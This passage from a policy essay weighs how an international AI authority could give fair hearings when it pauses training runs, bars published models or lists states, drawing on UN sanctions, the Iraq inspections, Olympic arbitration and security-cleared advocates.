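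But the calculation assumes that governments carry out every order. If they carry out only some, and hearings raise that share, the gap grows in proportion. In the first example, a 3.5 percent increase is enough to make up for the violators the hearing lets go. Going from 80 to 83 of every 100 orders would suffice. The UN evidence cannot establish that hearings would have even this effect, but it makes an effect of that size plausible.

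Powerful states might not accept a body just because they could contest its findings. The United States accepted binding rulings at the WTO, then disabled the appeal body when it disliked the results. *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* (2022), a case study of the Ombudsperson, predicts that states will prefer procedures that are more flexible and less intrusive than courts. Eckert and colleagues themselves opposed making the Ombudsperson's decisions formally binding, partly because a rigid system could stop the committee from acting effectively.

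The Iraq war supports the defenders' premise that an independent body can test intelligence and expose forgeries, but it is evidence against their premise that the body's findings can restrain states. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States led an invasion less than two weeks later anyway. A credible ruling may persuade hesitant governments not to join an attack, but it cannot hold back a state that has already decided to strike.

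### Designs for speed and fairness

A short order that lapses unless confirmed protects the target from an authority that acts and then fails to follow up. In American federal courts, for example, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it for the same period.

If an order expires unless it is confirmed in time, a violator could withhold its logs until the order ran out. The time limit should therefore pause while the target is withholding records that the authority has specifically requested. A panel should decide whether to confirm the order, because in a council of governments with vetoes, any one of them could free its own company by refusing to vote. The three-year limit on UN listings that Eckert and colleagues suggested has the same problem. If renewal needed consensus,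 a single government could end any listing.

The panel would have to exist before the dispute. At the Olympic Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport keeps arbitrators on site who aim to decide within 24 hours. A similar standing panel for AI could be worth funding even in a year with few disputes, because even at $30 million a year it would cost no more than 15 days of one mistaken pause.

The main problem with fast decisions is that they rest on incomplete evidence. In February 2022, Olympic arbitrators let the Russian skater Kamila Valieva compete after a positive drug test, without deciding whether she had broken the rules. Almost two years later, the Court of Arbitration for Sport disqualified her retroactively to the date of the test. Sports officials could reallocate the medals, but an AI authority could not recall a model that a developer had finished and published while its case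 was pending. The panel should therefore decide quickly only whether a temporary order continues, and leave a full hearing to decide whether there was a violation.

Security-cleared advocates could challenge closed evidence on the target's behalf without exposing the source. But the European Court of Human Rights held in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) that an advocate cannot do this usefully unless the client knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, so the target would still need a summary of them.

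Rival powers would also have to agree on who grants the clearance. An American agency would not show satellite images to a lawyer vetted only by China. Each major power could clear its own pool of advocates, and the target could choose one from the pool of the state that supplied the evidence. That would keep the evidence secret, but a Chinese company might not trust an American advocate to challenge American intelligence.

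Independent experts are scarce. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR needed Anthropic's consent for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An AI agreement should give advocates and their experts a right to the evidence, so that nobody can punish them for doing their job.

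Compensation gives the authority a reason to be careful, but governments might treat the payment as a fee for delaying a competitor. A six-month pause at $2 million a day would cost about $360 million, which a rival state could consider cheap. Compensation therefore cannot replace a quick review, and a state that knowingly supplied false evidence should pay the compensation itself instead of sharing the cost with the other members.

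### A paused run, a barred model and a listed state

How much due process helps the enforcer depends partly on how many others have to cooperate for the order to work. A pause needs only the firm, or whoever controls its data centre, and a government willing to enforce it. The danger may also be days away. Critics of strong due process are most convincing in this case, so the hearing can come after the pause. Fairness mainly helps later, when State A has to decide whether to enforce the next pause.

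Enforcing a ban on a published model depends on websites, cloud companies and courts in dozens of countries. A judge in any of those countries can let the model back onto the market, so the authority has more to gain from an order that will survive review. It can usually share better evidence too, because laboratories in several countries can test the same model. Critics' concern about advance warning applies mainly before the model's weights are public.

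Listing a state works only if others trust the list. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a review of UN sanctions was told that their effectiveness depended on a shared conviction in the region that they were just. For AI, the opinions of the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines would matter most. If those countries thought a rival had engineered the listing of State A, they might keep selling to State A. The critics' premises hardly apply here, because notice would mainly give State A time to fix its oversight, as the authority wants.
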